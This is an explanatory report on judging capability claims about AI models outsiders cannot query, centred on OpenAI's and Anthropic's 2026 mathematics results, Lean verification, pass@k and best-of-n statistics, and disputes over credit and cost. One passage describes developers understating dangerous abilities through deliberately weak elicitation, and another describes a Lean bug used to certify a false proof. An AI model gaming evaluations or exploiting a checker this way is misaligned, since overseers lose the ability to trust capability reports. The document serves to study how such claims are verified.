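# Evidence for capability claims about AI models that outsiders cannot query

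## What does a company claim when it reports on a model nobody else can use?

AI companies often announce what a model can do before they let anyone else use it, and by late 2026 many of the most striking results in the field came from such models. An *unreleased model* is one that its developer runs but the public cannot query. Outsiders may see some of what the model produced, such as a proof or a computer program, but they cannot give it a new problem or repeat the same one, so they have to judge the company's account from what it chooses to publish. Mathematicians have faced this difficulty most publicly, but regulators face it too when they want to know whether a model inside a company could help someone break into computer networks or build a weapon.

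On October 6, 2026, OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, published hundreds of papers on open mathematical problems, produced by a model that nobody outside the company could run. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* says the average result took roughly as much computation as three hours of thinking on ChatGPT Pro, a paid version of the company's chatbot. According to *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026), the company also said that most results came from a single prompt to a single AI agent, a model that works through many steps by itself. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, holds that such single-prompt claims remain unverified until other people can replicate them. *AI employees sound alarm* (Mills, 2026) describes a similar case at Anthropic, where a mathematician used an unreleased version of the company's model Claude to prove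 the Riemann hypothesis.

### The claims inside one announcement

Sutherland's objection applies to how the proofs were produced, which is what most of the claims in such an announcement are about. It does not apply to the proofs themselves, which anyone with the training can check for mistakes. In *On mass-produced math*, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) asked separately whether the proofs in the October release were correct, how often the model succeeded, what OpenAI had kept hidden and how much the work cost. A fuller split has six claims, any one of which can be false while the rest are true: the output is correct; this model produced it; humans helped only as stated; the work cost what the company says it cost; the model succeeds at the stated rate; and the solution was not already in the model's training data.

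Correctness is the easiest claim to settle from outside. In May 2026 an OpenAI model produced a counterexample in a geometry problem that Paul Erdős had posed in 1946, and the company privately asked the mathematicians Litt, Sawin, Gowers and several others to verify the proof, according to Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet*. They needed the proof and their own expertise, but no access to the model. Companies sometimes get this claim wrong. First Proof, a challenge from February 2026, consisted of ten research-level problems with unpublished solutions. OpenAI ran an internal model on all ten and at first claimed six, by Anthropic's (2026) count in a roundup that month. Because the proofs were public, experts were able to find that one in which OpenAI had been confident was wrong, and the company lowered its claim to at least five, as Digital Watch's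 *OpenAI model revises proof claim* reported.

A correct proof doesn't show whether it came from one model, several models or partly from a person. In the First Proof work, the internal model exchanged text with ChatGPT for verification, formatting and style, so the finished proofs were the work of more than one system. The rules forbade human help, yet according to The Stack, researchers also prompted the model along the way and did not keep clear records of the transcripts. Digital Watch describes the prompting as requests to refine or clarify an argument. Even that is help, because an expert who asks a model to look at a step again has told it where the weakness is. OpenAI later said it had a technique that would give similar results with no human intervention, and that it had tried the technique on one of the proofs.

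Claims about cost need close reading. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, published in August 2026, put the cost of the tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes) "needed to find solutions" to all ten problems at about $2,000. That phrase may or may not cover failed runs, and it leaves out the labor of the people who then used the model to help turn its arguments into manuscripts. Readers would need the cost of both that labor and any failed runs to judge how soon such results will be cheap for everybody.

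A claim that a solution is new can be false even when the mathematics is correct. In October 2025, Kevin Weil, an OpenAI vice president, announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten previously unsolved Erdős problems. Weil deleted the post after Thomas Bloom, who maintains the website that lists those problems, objected (Ha, 2025, *OpenAI’s ‘embarrassing’ math*). According to Mentat's *The redemption proof* (2026), the model had found solutions that other people had already published. This was useful literature search, but it was not evidence that GPT-5 could solve an open problem. The designers of First Proof kept their answers unpublished so that a model could not find them in the literature.

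Each claim in an announcement should be judged separately, though readers tend to accept or reject the announcement whole. Someone who gives each of the six claims a 90% chance of being true, and treats them as independent, should give all six together about a 53% chance (0.9⁶ ≈ 0.53). In practice the claims are correlated, since a company that is careless about one is probably careless about others. The true figure would therefore be somewhat higher, but it can never exceed the probability of the least likely claim.

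Outsiders usually cannot verify a developer's claims from the documents it publishes. Chaudhury's *From Claim to Check* audited 61 claims from 16 public disclosures by 12 model developers and found that a reader could validate only 21% of them using what the developer had released alongside the claim. The main faults were ambiguous wording, incomplete descriptions of the test protocol and missing access to the context of the evaluation. Chaudhury built the rubric for this audit and presents it as a proof of concept, so the percentage is rough, but the rubric would have to be much looser for most of the claims to pass.

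### The conditions of a run

Several of the six claims concern the conditions under which a model worked. One such condition is *inference compute*, also called test-time compute, which is the computation a model uses while working on a task rather than during training. More inference compute often improves a model's answers. In a 2025 interview with Scientific American, OpenAI researchers described letting a model think about mathematics problems for hours and spoke of "surprising gains" from the extra time.

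A *scaffold* is the software around a model that gives it tools, memory, repeated attempts or other agents to work with. OpenAI's results from autumn 2026 show how much scaffolds can vary. In September, it solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million each. This took a swarm of 10,000 agents and millions of dollars in computing power, according to a Scientific American report excerpted in Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026). For most of the October results, OpenAI described one agent and one prompt. "An internal model solved it" is a fair summary of both, but a reader can learn almost nothing from it about what a single copy of the model can do in an afternoon. Marcus (2026), in *Brief remark on OpenAI’s giant math drop*, complained that readers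 could not tell whether the model wrote each proof in one go and then had it checked by computer, or went back and forth with the checker many times. The second is a different ability, and might not carry over to fields where no automatic checker exists. Marcus went too far in adding that nothing was known about the failure rate, because OpenAI had disclosed how many problems it gave the model.

*Elicitation* is the effort to get a model's best performance through better prompts, better tools, more inference compute or fine-tuning (further training for a particular kind of task). A *transcript* is the full, timestamped record of a run, including every prompt, everything the model wrote and every use of a tool. Readers could use a transcript to answer many questions about human help and the scaffold. For ten of the October results, OpenAI published the prompts and a summary of the model's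 reasoning. A summary is much weaker evidence than a transcript because whoever writes it decides what to leave out.

### Once, how often, and never

An *existence claim* is a claim that a model did something at least once. One verified case establishes it, no matter how many times the model failed before, provided the model really did the work. Most announcements of mathematical breakthroughs are existence claims.

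A *rate claim* is about how often a model succeeds on a stated set of tasks under stated conditions. A list of successes can't establish it, however long the list is. The reader also needs the *denominator*, meaning all the tasks and attempts from which the company drew its successes, including failures, and an account of how the company picked the tasks. If a company publishes only ten solved problems, readers can't tell whether the model attempted ten or a thousand. In October OpenAI did give a figure, 372 problems with results out of about 4,000, so readers could at least work out that the model made reportable progress on roughly 9% of them.

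An *absence claim* is a claim that a model cannot do something, usually something dangerous. It is the hardest kind of claim to support because it covers every prompt, tool and budget that anyone might try, and a single success refutes it. A failed test is weak evidence unless the testers worked hard to elicit the capability. The Decoder's *OpenAI announces its next major model Astra* reported that when OpenAI announced its ten mathematical results in August 2026, its researcher Noam Brown wrote that the company had also tried other major problems and had solved no Millennium Prize Problem "(yet)". Brown added that OpenAI had not spent much on each problem and could push test-time compute much further. A solution to Navier–Stokes, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, followed in September. It came from a newer model and a far larger budget, so outsiders cannot tell which made the difference.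 Still, a reader who had taken August's failures as a limit on what OpenAI's models could do would have been wrong within weeks. The same mistake about hacking or biological weapons could do real harm.

### Degrees of access

How far outsiders can test a company's claims about a model depends on how much access it gives them. At the lowest level, they have only the company's statement. OpenAI wrote in *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*, a post of September 21, 2026, that a model it had begun training on August 28 had resolved more than 100 long-standing open problems. The large collection of papers that came two weeks later gave outsiders a second level of access, letting them inspect the outputs but still not the system. Some companies also let chosen testers query a model before release, usually under confidentiality terms that limit what the testers may say. Access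 widens when a company offers the model to selected customers, and again when it releases it to anyone with an account. Outsiders have the fullest access when the company publishes the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, because they can then run it on their own machines.

Releasing a model later only partly helps outsiders check an earlier claim. OpenAI credited its August results to "an internal version of Astra". Anyone who tries the same ten problems on the Astra that OpenAI later sold may be testing a different version with less inference compute, and any model can now find the solutions online. A fair replication needs new problems of similar difficulty, which are scarce when the originals are famous open problems. Some mathematicians would prefer that companies avoid creating this difficulty. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers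 challenge its closed model* (2026) reported that the advisory group OpenAI consulted about publication had asked developers to stop testing advanced problems on proprietary models, and that OpenAI declined.

### How far a report should move a reader

Without access, a reader can still ask how much likelier the report is if the claim is true than if it is false. That number is the *likelihood ratio*:

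likelihood ratio = P(report, if the claim is true) ÷ P(report, if the claim is false)

The odds that the reader gave the claim beforehand, multiplied by this ratio, are the odds the reader should give it afterwards.

Suppose a reader thinks the odds are 1 to 4, or 20%, that a hidden model solved some problem without human help, and that the company would publish its report with probability 90% if this were true and 15% if it were false. The ratio of these probabilities is 6, so the report should raise the reader's odds to 6 to 4, or 60%. Probabilities of 30% and 5% would have the same effect, because only the ratio matters. If the company would have published the report either way, the ratio is close to 1 and the reader's estimate should stay close to 20%, however detailed or confidently worded the report is.

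The ratio has to be worked out separately for each claim. A correct proof of a famous open problem is overwhelming evidence that somebody or something solved it. But the same proof would exist whether the model needed one prompt or fifty, so its ratio for the single-prompt claim is about 1, and the evidence for that claim is the company's word. That word is some evidence, because the risk of being caught makes a false report less likely and so raises the ratio. Employees can leak, and outsiders do catch false claims, as Weil's deleted post shows. A company that expects to sell the model soon also knows that customers will try it themselves, and OpenAI has said it is working to release the model behind the October results. A second piece of evidence with a ratio of 6 would raise the reader's odds from 6 to 4 up to 36 to 4, or 90%, but only if it is independent of the first, so a blog post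 and an executive's message repeating it count as one piece of evidence.

### Reasons to overstate and reasons to understate

Incentives can raise the denominator of the ratio. Impressive results attract customers, investors and new staff, so a company can gain from a flattering report even when the evidence is weak. If this incentive raised the probability of a false report in the example from 15% to 45%, the ratio would drop from 6 to 2, leaving the reader with odds of 2 to 4, or a probability of about 33%. This can happen without anyone lying, because staff who are excited about a result may fail to look for the earlier publication or the helpful prompt. The pressure has, if anything, grown now that Anthropic has sold shares to the public and has a stock price to consider.

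For dangerous abilities, a company can instead have an incentive to understate what its model can do. Where a safety rule requires stronger security, more testing or a delayed release once a model reaches some level of ability, the company saves money and time by finding that the model falls short of it. An OpenAI spokesperson told Mills that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. The same incentive favors weak testing, such as using plain prompts, skipping fine-tuning and stopping early. Such testing would lead to a report of "no dangerous ability found" whether or not the ability was there, so the likelihood ratio would be near 1. An admission that a model has a dangerous ability is more credible if it forces the company to give up a launch, because the company has little reason to make it falsely.

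A warning that a model is too powerful to release is an exception even to that rule, because it also advertises the model's power. Mills drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with the debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI, who said that both companies had unreleased models far stronger than their public ones. These accounts deserve less skepticism than marketing would, because the employees among the sources also said they feared that executives would choose profits over safety. So many people telling a similar story is also better evidence than one company's press release. It supports the claim that stronger models exist, but it is little evidence of how much stronger they are, at which tasks, or at what cost.

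## What does a correct answer prove about the model that produced it?

Outsiders can check a mathematical proof without the model that wrote it, and the same is true of a few other kinds of output. Leonhard Euler conjectured in the eighteenth century that no fifth power of a whole number is the sum of fewer than five others, and in 1966 Lander and Parkin published a counterexample:

27⁵ + 84⁵ + 110⁵ + 133⁵ = 144⁵

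A reader with a calculator can confirm Lander and Parkin's equation in a minute or two. They found it by computer search, but nobody could tell that from the equation itself. Attacks on ciphers are also fairly easy to check. A tester makes a fresh secret key, runs the attack using only what a real attacker could see, and checks whether it recovers the key. If the attack weakens the cipher without making it practical to break, cryptographers can try it on a smaller version and estimate how much computation the full one would take.

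These checks don't depend on who or what found the answer, so they work without the model but are very little evidence about the answer's source.

### What a Lean check leaves open

OpenAI published *formal proofs* with both its ten results of August 2026 and its Navier–Stokes solution in September. A formal proof is written in a language such as Lean so that a computer can check every step. In Lean, a small program called the *kernel* confirms that each step follows from the definitions and axioms. As the IT company noze explains in *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (2026), the kernel checks a proof the same way whether a mathematician, a student or a language model wrote it.

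Errors in Lean itself are a small worry. A commenter on *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026), a post on the theoretical computer science blog Computational Complexity, asked better-informed people about such bugs and came to think they appear only in contrived examples. The commenter thought it more likely that somebody had coded the problem into Lean incorrectly.

The kernel can't detect that mistake, because it checks only the theorem as written in Lean. Suppose someone formalizes a theorem about all real numbers whose square is negative. Lean will accept a proof of any conclusion about them, because no such numbers exist. *What Has Actually Been Proved?* (2026), which presents a tool for comparing papers with their Lean code, describes a more ordinary case, in which a project compiles although its theorem is weaker than the one in the paper. In January 2026, Tomas Skrivan had already concluded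 on the Lean Zulip (2026), a chat forum for Lean users, that a public Lean statement of the Navier–Stokes problem was wrong. Somebody had used that statement in a claimed solution. If Skrivan was right, even a flawless proof of it would have left the real problem unsolved.

Authors can reduce this risk. *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026) reports that a model solved nine of 100 open conjectures. The researchers had one model translate each Lean statement back into literal English, told to preserve any mistakes, and had another compare the English with the original. This should catch a missing condition or a changed conclusion. But both models may miss the same error, so it is still worth having a human expert read the statement, which is usually far shorter than the proof.

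Someone writing a proof in Lean can also assume something instead of proving it, either by declaring an extra axiom or by leaving a gap marked with the word "sorry". Lean has a command that lists everything a theorem depends on, including gaps in other files. Ordinary mathematics in Lean rests on three standard axioms, so a reader checks the list for any others. *A "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026), published in September by the security firm Trail of Bits, showed why this check matters. The firm's staff had found a bug in the function that Lean uses to cut up text. For a piece of text at an extremely distant position, the function's logical definition gave an empty string, while its compiled version gave back the entire text. This made it possible to prove in Lean that the same piece was both empty and not empty, and anything follows from a contradiction, including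 Fermat's Last Theorem.

The trick required a command that relies on the compiled code being correct, and that command appeared in the list as a fourth axiom. Anyone who printed the list would have seen it, and the kernel was not at fault. Adding an axiom isn't always dishonest, since an author may want to assume a known theorem that is too hard to formalize. Still, Jason Rute estimated on the Lean Zulip (2025) that each extra axiom makes a proof "twice as hard to trust".

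Once an expert has reviewed the statement and axioms of a Lean proof, a reader can be about as sure of the theorem as of anything in mathematics. The reader still doesn't know who had the ideas, how much people helped or how much computing the proof took. A Lean project may name the model that wrote it, but the company supplies that name and the kernel doesn't check it.

### The ten results of August 2026

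OpenAI's release of August 1, 2026 shows how large the gap can be between evidence about theorems and evidence about a model. OpenAI published extensive evidence about the theorems, including a 249-page manuscript and Lean files for all ten results. noze reported that the main files had no gaps, used only the standard axioms and avoided the command that trusts compiled code. OpenAI also listed the twelve main statements with their exact names in the code, so an expert can check the translation into Lean by reading twelve statements instead of 249 pages.

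People have checked the manuscript as well. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *A Human Audit of OpenAI's AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs*, went through 18 reports on its ten chapters and found no confirmed error in a main result. One apparent error, in the chapter on quantum games, arose during the review when software that extracted text from the PDF dropped a bar over a symbol, which turned a probability of failure into a probability of success. The weakest chapter is the one on Ehrhart's volume conjecture, where one specialist found several steps too compressed to verify. That is a problem with the written argument, and the theorem is still true if the Lean statement matches Ehrhart's conjecture.

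The audit is not fully independent. Its two authors organized the reviewing project, contributed to the reports and used generative AI to help write the article. Three of the chapters have only one report each. Later work by other mathematicians is better evidence. One OpenAI result concerns the closest vector problem, which is to find the point in a lattice (a regular grid in n dimensions) nearest to a given point. OpenAI proved that even finding a lattice point within a factor of n^(1/400) of the shortest distance is hard. According to Sienicki and Sienicki, a mathematician named Song has since raised that factor to nearly n^(1/8). Song's theorem implies OpenAI's if the two use the same definitions.

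But all this checking concerns the mathematics. The audit relies on OpenAI's own account of where the arguments came from. According to that account, the model found the arguments, people prepared the manuscripts with the model's help, and the model then wrote the Lean files. OpenAI also released a model-written description of the model's thinking for each result. The programmer Simon Willison described these documents as reconstructions based on reasoning traces that OpenAI did not publish, and wanted to see the prompts as well. Henry Yuen, a computer scientist who spent years on the problem about quantum games, found the document for that problem "interesting but opaque" because it stated the problem and then went straight to the key idea. Such a document may help a specialist understand a proof, but it is poor evidence of how the model found it, since the model could write an equally smooth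 account of an argument that a person had suggested.

Accounts of the cost differ by a factor of ten. Willison read the announcement to mean that each result cost less than $2,000, whereas Scientific American's *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* gave $2,000 as the total. The magazine was right, because OpenAI gave a single sum for the "total number of tokens" behind all ten solutions, which comes to about $200 per problem. OpenAI calculated that sum at the public price of Sol, a different model, so it reflects how much text Astra processed, not what OpenAI paid to run it. Readers can't confirm even the amount of text from the proofs, because a short proof may come from a very long search.

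The claim to originality held up least well. OpenAI had said that there had been no progress on the problems' main results for at least a decade. Stephen Miller, a mathematician at Yeshiva University, told Scientific American that the proof about packing spheres in high dimensions depended on an argument he and a collaborator had published in 2016, and that OpenAI's paper presented this argument as its own. The construction of a non-sofic group, a kind of group that mathematicians had long suspected might exist, combined ideas from papers published in 2016 and 2019. OpenAI reworded its announcement and promised small updates to the paper.

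Lean could not have caught any of this, because it checks whether a proof is valid, not whether it cites its sources. The results are still valuable despite the missing citations. Nobody else had combined those two papers to build a non-sofic group, and Andreas Thom, a co-author of the 2019 paper, called the result "creative and at the same time elementary". But the missing citations change what kind of ability the result is evidence of. It is evidence that the model can combine known ideas with great patience, which is useful, but a reader who believed the original announcement would have credited the model with inventing more than it did.

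The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, gave the same ten problems to the company's Claude Fable, which was already on sale. Within a day, Alpöge announced solutions to five of them, produced from a generic prompt without internet access. Anthropic competes with OpenAI, which is some reason for caution. If the report is right, though, correct proofs of those five problems are weak evidence that Astra was much stronger than models the public could already use.

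Mowshowitz partly defends OpenAI. Alpöge knew that a model had just solved these ten problems, whereas OpenAI had to discover which problems a model could solve, and people may not have bothered to ask the older models. OpenAI could have helped separate the two explanations by first giving Sol the same problems with a similar budget, which Mowshowitz thinks would have been more responsible.

### The Navier–Stokes proof

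The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. The prize problem asks whether a fluid that starts out moving smoothly can develop a *singularity*, where its speed grows without limit within a finite time. On September 8, 2026, OpenAI published a 166-page proof that it can, and a Lean version of the proof. A proof of any of four statements counts as a solution under the official rules, and OpenAI proved the two that allow a smooth outside force to act on the fluid. Popular AI (2026), in *OpenAI says AI solved a $1 million math problem*, points out that this is a legitimate solution under the official wording, but that many people take the problem to ask whether a fluid can break down without an outside force. The theorem does not answer that question.

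OpenAI disclosed much more about this run than about the August ones. According to *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), the company's 10,000 agents could run code and read a stored copy of the internet. They reached the solution about 88 hours after the first agents started, and another model took 17 more hours to produce the Lean version. Agents working on Navier–Stokes exchanged 2.7 million messages and produced about 130 billion tokens, out of 300 billion for all the problems attempted.

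Willison calculated that 300 billion tokens would cost $15 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra, which would make the Navier–Stokes share about $6.5 million. The internal model may cost more or less than Astra to run. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that OpenAI executives gave reporters a figure of "millions of dollars". This agrees with Willison's estimate but only weakly confirms it, because his calculation starts from OpenAI's own token count.

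The model had help from OpenAI's staff, who chose the problems and gave separate groups of agents different versions of them. The staff also assigned some easier problems, and about 100 agents solved one of these, on the Euler equations (the Navier–Stokes equations without viscosity), in roughly 50 hours. The staff decided that this made Navier–Stokes the most promising target, so they moved agents over from other problems and gave them the Euler solution. They switched to a newer version of the model partway through. They also used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to collect the best ideas from each group and pass them to the others, including the group that found the proof.

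As OpenAI describes them, none of these interventions required a new idea about fluids, and it seems possible to automate most of them. Still, judging which partial success to pursue is a large part of a research supervisor's job. A commenter on Peter Woit's *A Modest Proposal* (2026), a blog post about the affair, recalled Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, saying that OpenAI had at first told him the model was given only the problem statement. By Buckmaster's account, the fuller story came out during the same conversation, but the proof would have been equally correct under either story.

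Buckmaster had a particular reason to ask, because he and Alpöge had been working on closely related problems. Hours before OpenAI's announcement, they released their own proof of a singularity in the Euler equations with an outside force, though they had not solved Navier–Stokes. According to Scientific American, Buckmaster alleged that OpenAI had heard about the pair's progress and adopted their method. OpenAI agrees that a rumor prompted its effort. It says it heard on September 1 that somebody had solved two Millennium Prize Problems, and only later realized that the rumor concerned Alpöge and Buckmaster. It denies that its researchers or agents saw any of this work before the pair made it public.

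Their ideas could also have reached the model through its training data. Popular AI reported that the pair had spent months putting unpublished drafts into Codex, and OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* says the company may train on what individuals type into ChatGPT and Codex unless they opt out. The pair had their Euler result by mid-August and OpenAI began training the new model on August 28, so the dates allow for this. OpenAI called it unlikely but wrote that it "cannot rule out" that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products had helped to improve its models. Buckmaster doesn't claim to know that it did. Thom has raised the same question about the non-sofic group and, according to Notebookcheck's *Plainly dishonest*, says OpenAI gave a misleading answer about whether it had trained on his private chats. The ideas in the 2016 and 2019 papers were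 already public, though, so the model could have learned them without the chats.

The resemblance between the Navier–Stokes proof and the pair's work also does little to settle whether anything leaked. Sébastien Bubeck, an OpenAI mathematician, said that the model had solved its Euler problem by totally different means, and that problem did not involve an outside force. Scientific American reported that the Navier–Stokes proof did use a method similar to the pair's. But the pair had built on a program that Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa started, as Computational Complexity noted, and OpenAI's paper presents its construction as part of a line of work that includes theirs, according to Popular AI. Some similarity would be unsurprising even without a leak. If a specialist found a trick that appears in the pair's private drafts and in OpenAI's proof but in none of the published papers,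 that would be stronger evidence of one. OpenAI could also search its training data for the drafts, which nobody outside the company can do.

Lean can't help with this question. Computational Complexity observed that mathematicians had begun to use Lean files as a kind of time-stamp, to claim a theorem before writing it up properly. A dated file shows that its publisher had the proof by that day, but not what the publisher or its model had read beforehand.

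The result is impressive even on the account least flattering to OpenAI. The pair had no solution to Navier–Stokes, so OpenAI's staff or its model supplied the rest. The proof therefore shows a good deal about what OpenAI can do with its model, its mathematicians and several million dollars of computing. Outsiders would need OpenAI's records to divide the credit among these and to determine how much of it belongs to people outside the company.

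### Other support for a claim about origin

Some announcements have come with better evidence about the process, or at least different evidence. The mathematicians who checked OpenAI's counterexample to Erdős's unit-distance problem in geometry in May 2026 also wrote a 19-page companion paper, which nine of them signed, according to noze. Their reputations are good reason to believe the mathematics. But OpenAI had sent them a finished proof, so they could not tell how many attempts the model had made or what anyone had suggested to it.

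In October 2026, the computer scientists Josh Alman and Virginia Vassilevska Williams published a refutation of the 3SUM hypothesis, which sets a limit on how fast a computer can find three numbers in a list that add up to zero. In a note on the write-up, Vassilevska Williams explained that an internal Anthropic model had produced the proof and that she and Alman had simplified and strengthened it. Her account is unusually credible because the two were giving away credit for a result that any computer scientist would be proud of, so it is good evidence that the original proof was not theirs. However, they were much less able to know what Anthropic's staff had done before the proof reached them.

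Anthropic made a more modest claim about its attack on HAWK, a candidate US standard for digital signatures that quantum computers could not forge. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) reports that the model worked with one researcher for 60 hours, at a cost of about $100,000, and found a way to halve the effective strength of HAWK's keys. Anthropic also published some of the prompts. One that Willison quoted begins "again we are not looking for low hanging fruit", and the word "again" suggests that the researcher had to repeat the instruction. A company that wanted to exaggerate its model's independence would probably have left that out. Outsiders still have to take Anthropic's word for the hours and the cost, but its claim needs less evidence than a claim of full autonomy would.

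### Whether the origin of a proof matters

Many mathematicians would say that how a proof was found doesn't matter to mathematics. In a discussion on the Lean Zulip (2025), Timothy Chow argued that once people have properly vetted an argument, "its origin doesn't matter, surely?" Mathematicians have never had to document how an idea came to them. A commenter on Woit's post imagined a mathematician who fills notebooks for years and then has the crucial thought while putting the bins out, and asked what it would mean to reproduce that. A proof that a computer can check is already easier to verify than most human research, so it can look like a double standard to also require a record of how the proof was found when the author is a machine.

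Woit had proposed such a demand, arguing that people who use AI agents to prove a theorem should explain in detail how they used them, much as an experimental scientist describes an apparatus. He told the commenter that he wanted this for reasons other than reproducibility. Mathematicians need to know how the new tools work so that they can use them too, and a record of the prompts and their dates would help settle disputes over priority. He also thought journals might want to treat a theorem that took one prompt differently from one that took human insight. Another commenter on *A Modest Proposal* pointed out that Alpöge had also announced results from Claude without releasing prompts or transcripts, so the complaint doesn't apply only to OpenAI.

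Chow is right about theorems. If the formal statement is faithful and the proof checks, the theorem is true, even if OpenAI made up its whole account of how the proof was found. But a company that announces a proof from an unreleased model usually wants the public to believe something about the model. OpenAI wrote in September that its goal in releasing the result was "to report on the substantial progress of our AI models". Mathematicians also care about where a proof came from when they are judging a person. A university considering whether to hire one of three co-authors will want to know which of them had the main idea, however sound the paper is, because it wants to predict what the candidate will do next.

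OpenAI seems to accept the principle. In August it justified not putting human names on proofs its model had generated by writing that attribution "should honestly reflect how a result was produced". It also offered to show Buckmaster and Alpöge every prompt it had used on Navier–Stokes, so it evidently kept a record it could share.

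## How do failed attempts and compute change what a success shows?

Even a complete record of how a model found a proof would leave out its failed runs. When OpenAI announced its ten solved problems in August 2026, it didn't say how many others the model had failed to solve, as Willison (2026) pointed out the same day. A month later theHigherGeometer (2026), a user of the mathematicians' social network Mathstodon, passed on a rumor from "inside sources" that OpenAI had tried about 500 problems to get its ten solutions, which would be a success rate of about 2%.

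The rumor is at best second-hand and may be wrong. If it is right, the ten theorems are still true, and the model can still sometimes solve open problems. But readers who know about the other 490 problems should think it very unlikely that the model would solve another open problem, even if the ten successes alone might have led them to expect it.

A list of successes is poor evidence of reliability because an unreliable model can produce one too. A model that solves 2% of open problems of some kind needs to try about 500 to reach ten solutions, while a model that solves 20% needs to try about 50. If neither company reports how many problems it tried, the two announcements look the same. The likelihood ratio is then about 1, so readers learn almost nothing about which kind of model produced the solutions.

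theHigherGeometer thought a 2% rate "a lot less shiny" than major progress on one famous problem that OpenAI had simply shown to its model. The arithmetic supports this. On a single problem named in advance, the stronger model has a 20% chance of success and the weaker a 2% chance, so a success multiplies the odds in favor of the stronger model by ten. The company has to name the problem publicly before trying it, though. Otherwise readers can't tell it from a problem that the company picked out afterwards.

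### Many attempts at one problem

A company can also get a success by trying the same problem many times. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, then

P(at least one success in n attempts) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

because (1 − p)ⁿ is the probability that all n attempts fail. A model that succeeds on 2% of its attempts has an 87% chance of at least one success in 100 attempts (1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.87). The company could then truthfully announce that the solution came from a single prompt to a single agent, because nothing stops it from sending the same prompt a hundred times.

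The formula is less useful when p is an average over problems of different difficulty. Suppose a model succeeds on 2% of its attempts because it always solves one problem in fifty and never solves the rest. A hundred attempts at each problem would still solve only 2% of the problems. If every problem were equally hard, the same average would mean that a hundred attempts at each solved 87% of them. A reader who knows only the average can therefore say only that the result would be between 2% and 87%, a range too wide to be much use.

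Testers therefore measure the effect of repeated attempts directly. Their usual measure is *pass@k*, the probability that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds. To estimate it, they run n attempts at the task (n must be at least k), count the number c that are correct, and calculate

pass@k ≈ 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts out of n, and C(n − c, k) is the number of ways to choose all k from the failures. The fraction is therefore the share of selections that contain no success. If a model gets 2 of 10 attempts right, there are 252 ways to choose five attempts, and 56 of them contain only failures, so the estimate of pass@5 is 1 − 56/252, or about 78%. Putting 2/10 into the earlier formula would give 67%. Estimates from that shortcut are too low on average, and the error is worst when n is small. For a set of tasks, testers average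 the estimates.

Pass@1 is the ordinary success rate, and pass@100 for the same model can be many times higher. A company that compares its new model's pass@100 with a rival model's pass@1 is mostly measuring the effect of allowing 100 attempts instead of one.

### Choosing among the attempts

Pass@k counts a task as solved if any of k attempts is right, even if nobody could tell which one. A company that has to submit a single answer can use *best-of-n* selection, in which the model makes n attempts and a grader picks one. The grader may be a person, another model or a program such as Lean. A best-of-n score can't be higher than pass@n, and it equals pass@n if the grader always picks a correct attempt when there is one.

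When correct answers are rare, even a fairly good grader can accept more wrong answers than correct ones. Suppose a model makes 100 attempts at a proof and two are correct. A grader that accepts every correct proof and one in 100 wrong ones would accept about three proofs, one of them wrong. If it instead accepted one in ten wrong proofs, it would accept about twelve, ten of them wrong, and a company that submitted one of these at random would usually submit a wrong proof.

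Lean nearly removes this problem, because it rejects any invalid proof of the formal statement. A company can therefore run a weak prover as many times as its compute allows and keep whatever passes. This makes a low success rate per attempt a much smaller handicap in mathematics than in medical advice, where nobody has a quick and reliable check. It is also a small handicap for a hacker, who can usually see whether an attack has worked.

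OpenAI's *first proof submissions*, about the ten-problem challenge of February 2026, says that for some problems the company submitted "the best of a few attempts, selected by human judgment". OpenAI's eventual claim of at least five correct proofs therefore reflects the work of both the model and mathematicians who could recognize a promising proof. A customer without such mathematicians might have done worse with the same model. OpenAI's staff also sometimes suggested that the model retry strategies that had looked fruitful earlier. Because this made the attempts dependent on one another, nobody could calculate a per-attempt success rate from the final score even if OpenAI published the number of attempts. OpenAI admitted that the work was a "fast sprint" and not a properly controlled evaluation.

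*Majority voting* needs no grader. The model answers the same question many times, and the tester takes the most common answer. This works when the right answer is more common than any particular wrong one. If a model is right 40% of the time and gives no single wrong answer more than 10% of the time, a vote over many attempts will nearly always be right. But if the model is right 30% of the time and gives the same wrong answer 35% of the time, the vote will nearly always be wrong, even though pass@k is close to 100% for large k. Voting is also little use for choosing a proof, since two correct proofs rarely match word for word.

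"The model solved it in 100 attempts" could describe any of these procedures, so a reader needs to know which one the company used and who or what graded the attempts.

### The release of October 2026

In its next large release, on October 6, 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts, grouped into 372 families of results, in a public GitHub repository. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI maths release*, reported from the repository that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, so readers could compare the number of results with the number of problems tried. The same model had solved Navier–Stokes a month earlier, but this time nearly every paper came from one prompt to one agent. The average result took about three hours of ChatGPT Pro computation. Leech and colleagues converted this, very roughly, into 1 to 20 million tokens and $100 to $1,000 per result, which is far too little for a swarm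 of 10,000 agents.

OpenAI claimed full solutions to 63% of the 372 problems and solutions to special cases of another 27%. Leech and colleagues found that 42% came with a complete Lean proof by October 10, and OpenAI promised to add more. OpenAI warned that some results without a Lean version could have issues and said it would fix them quickly.

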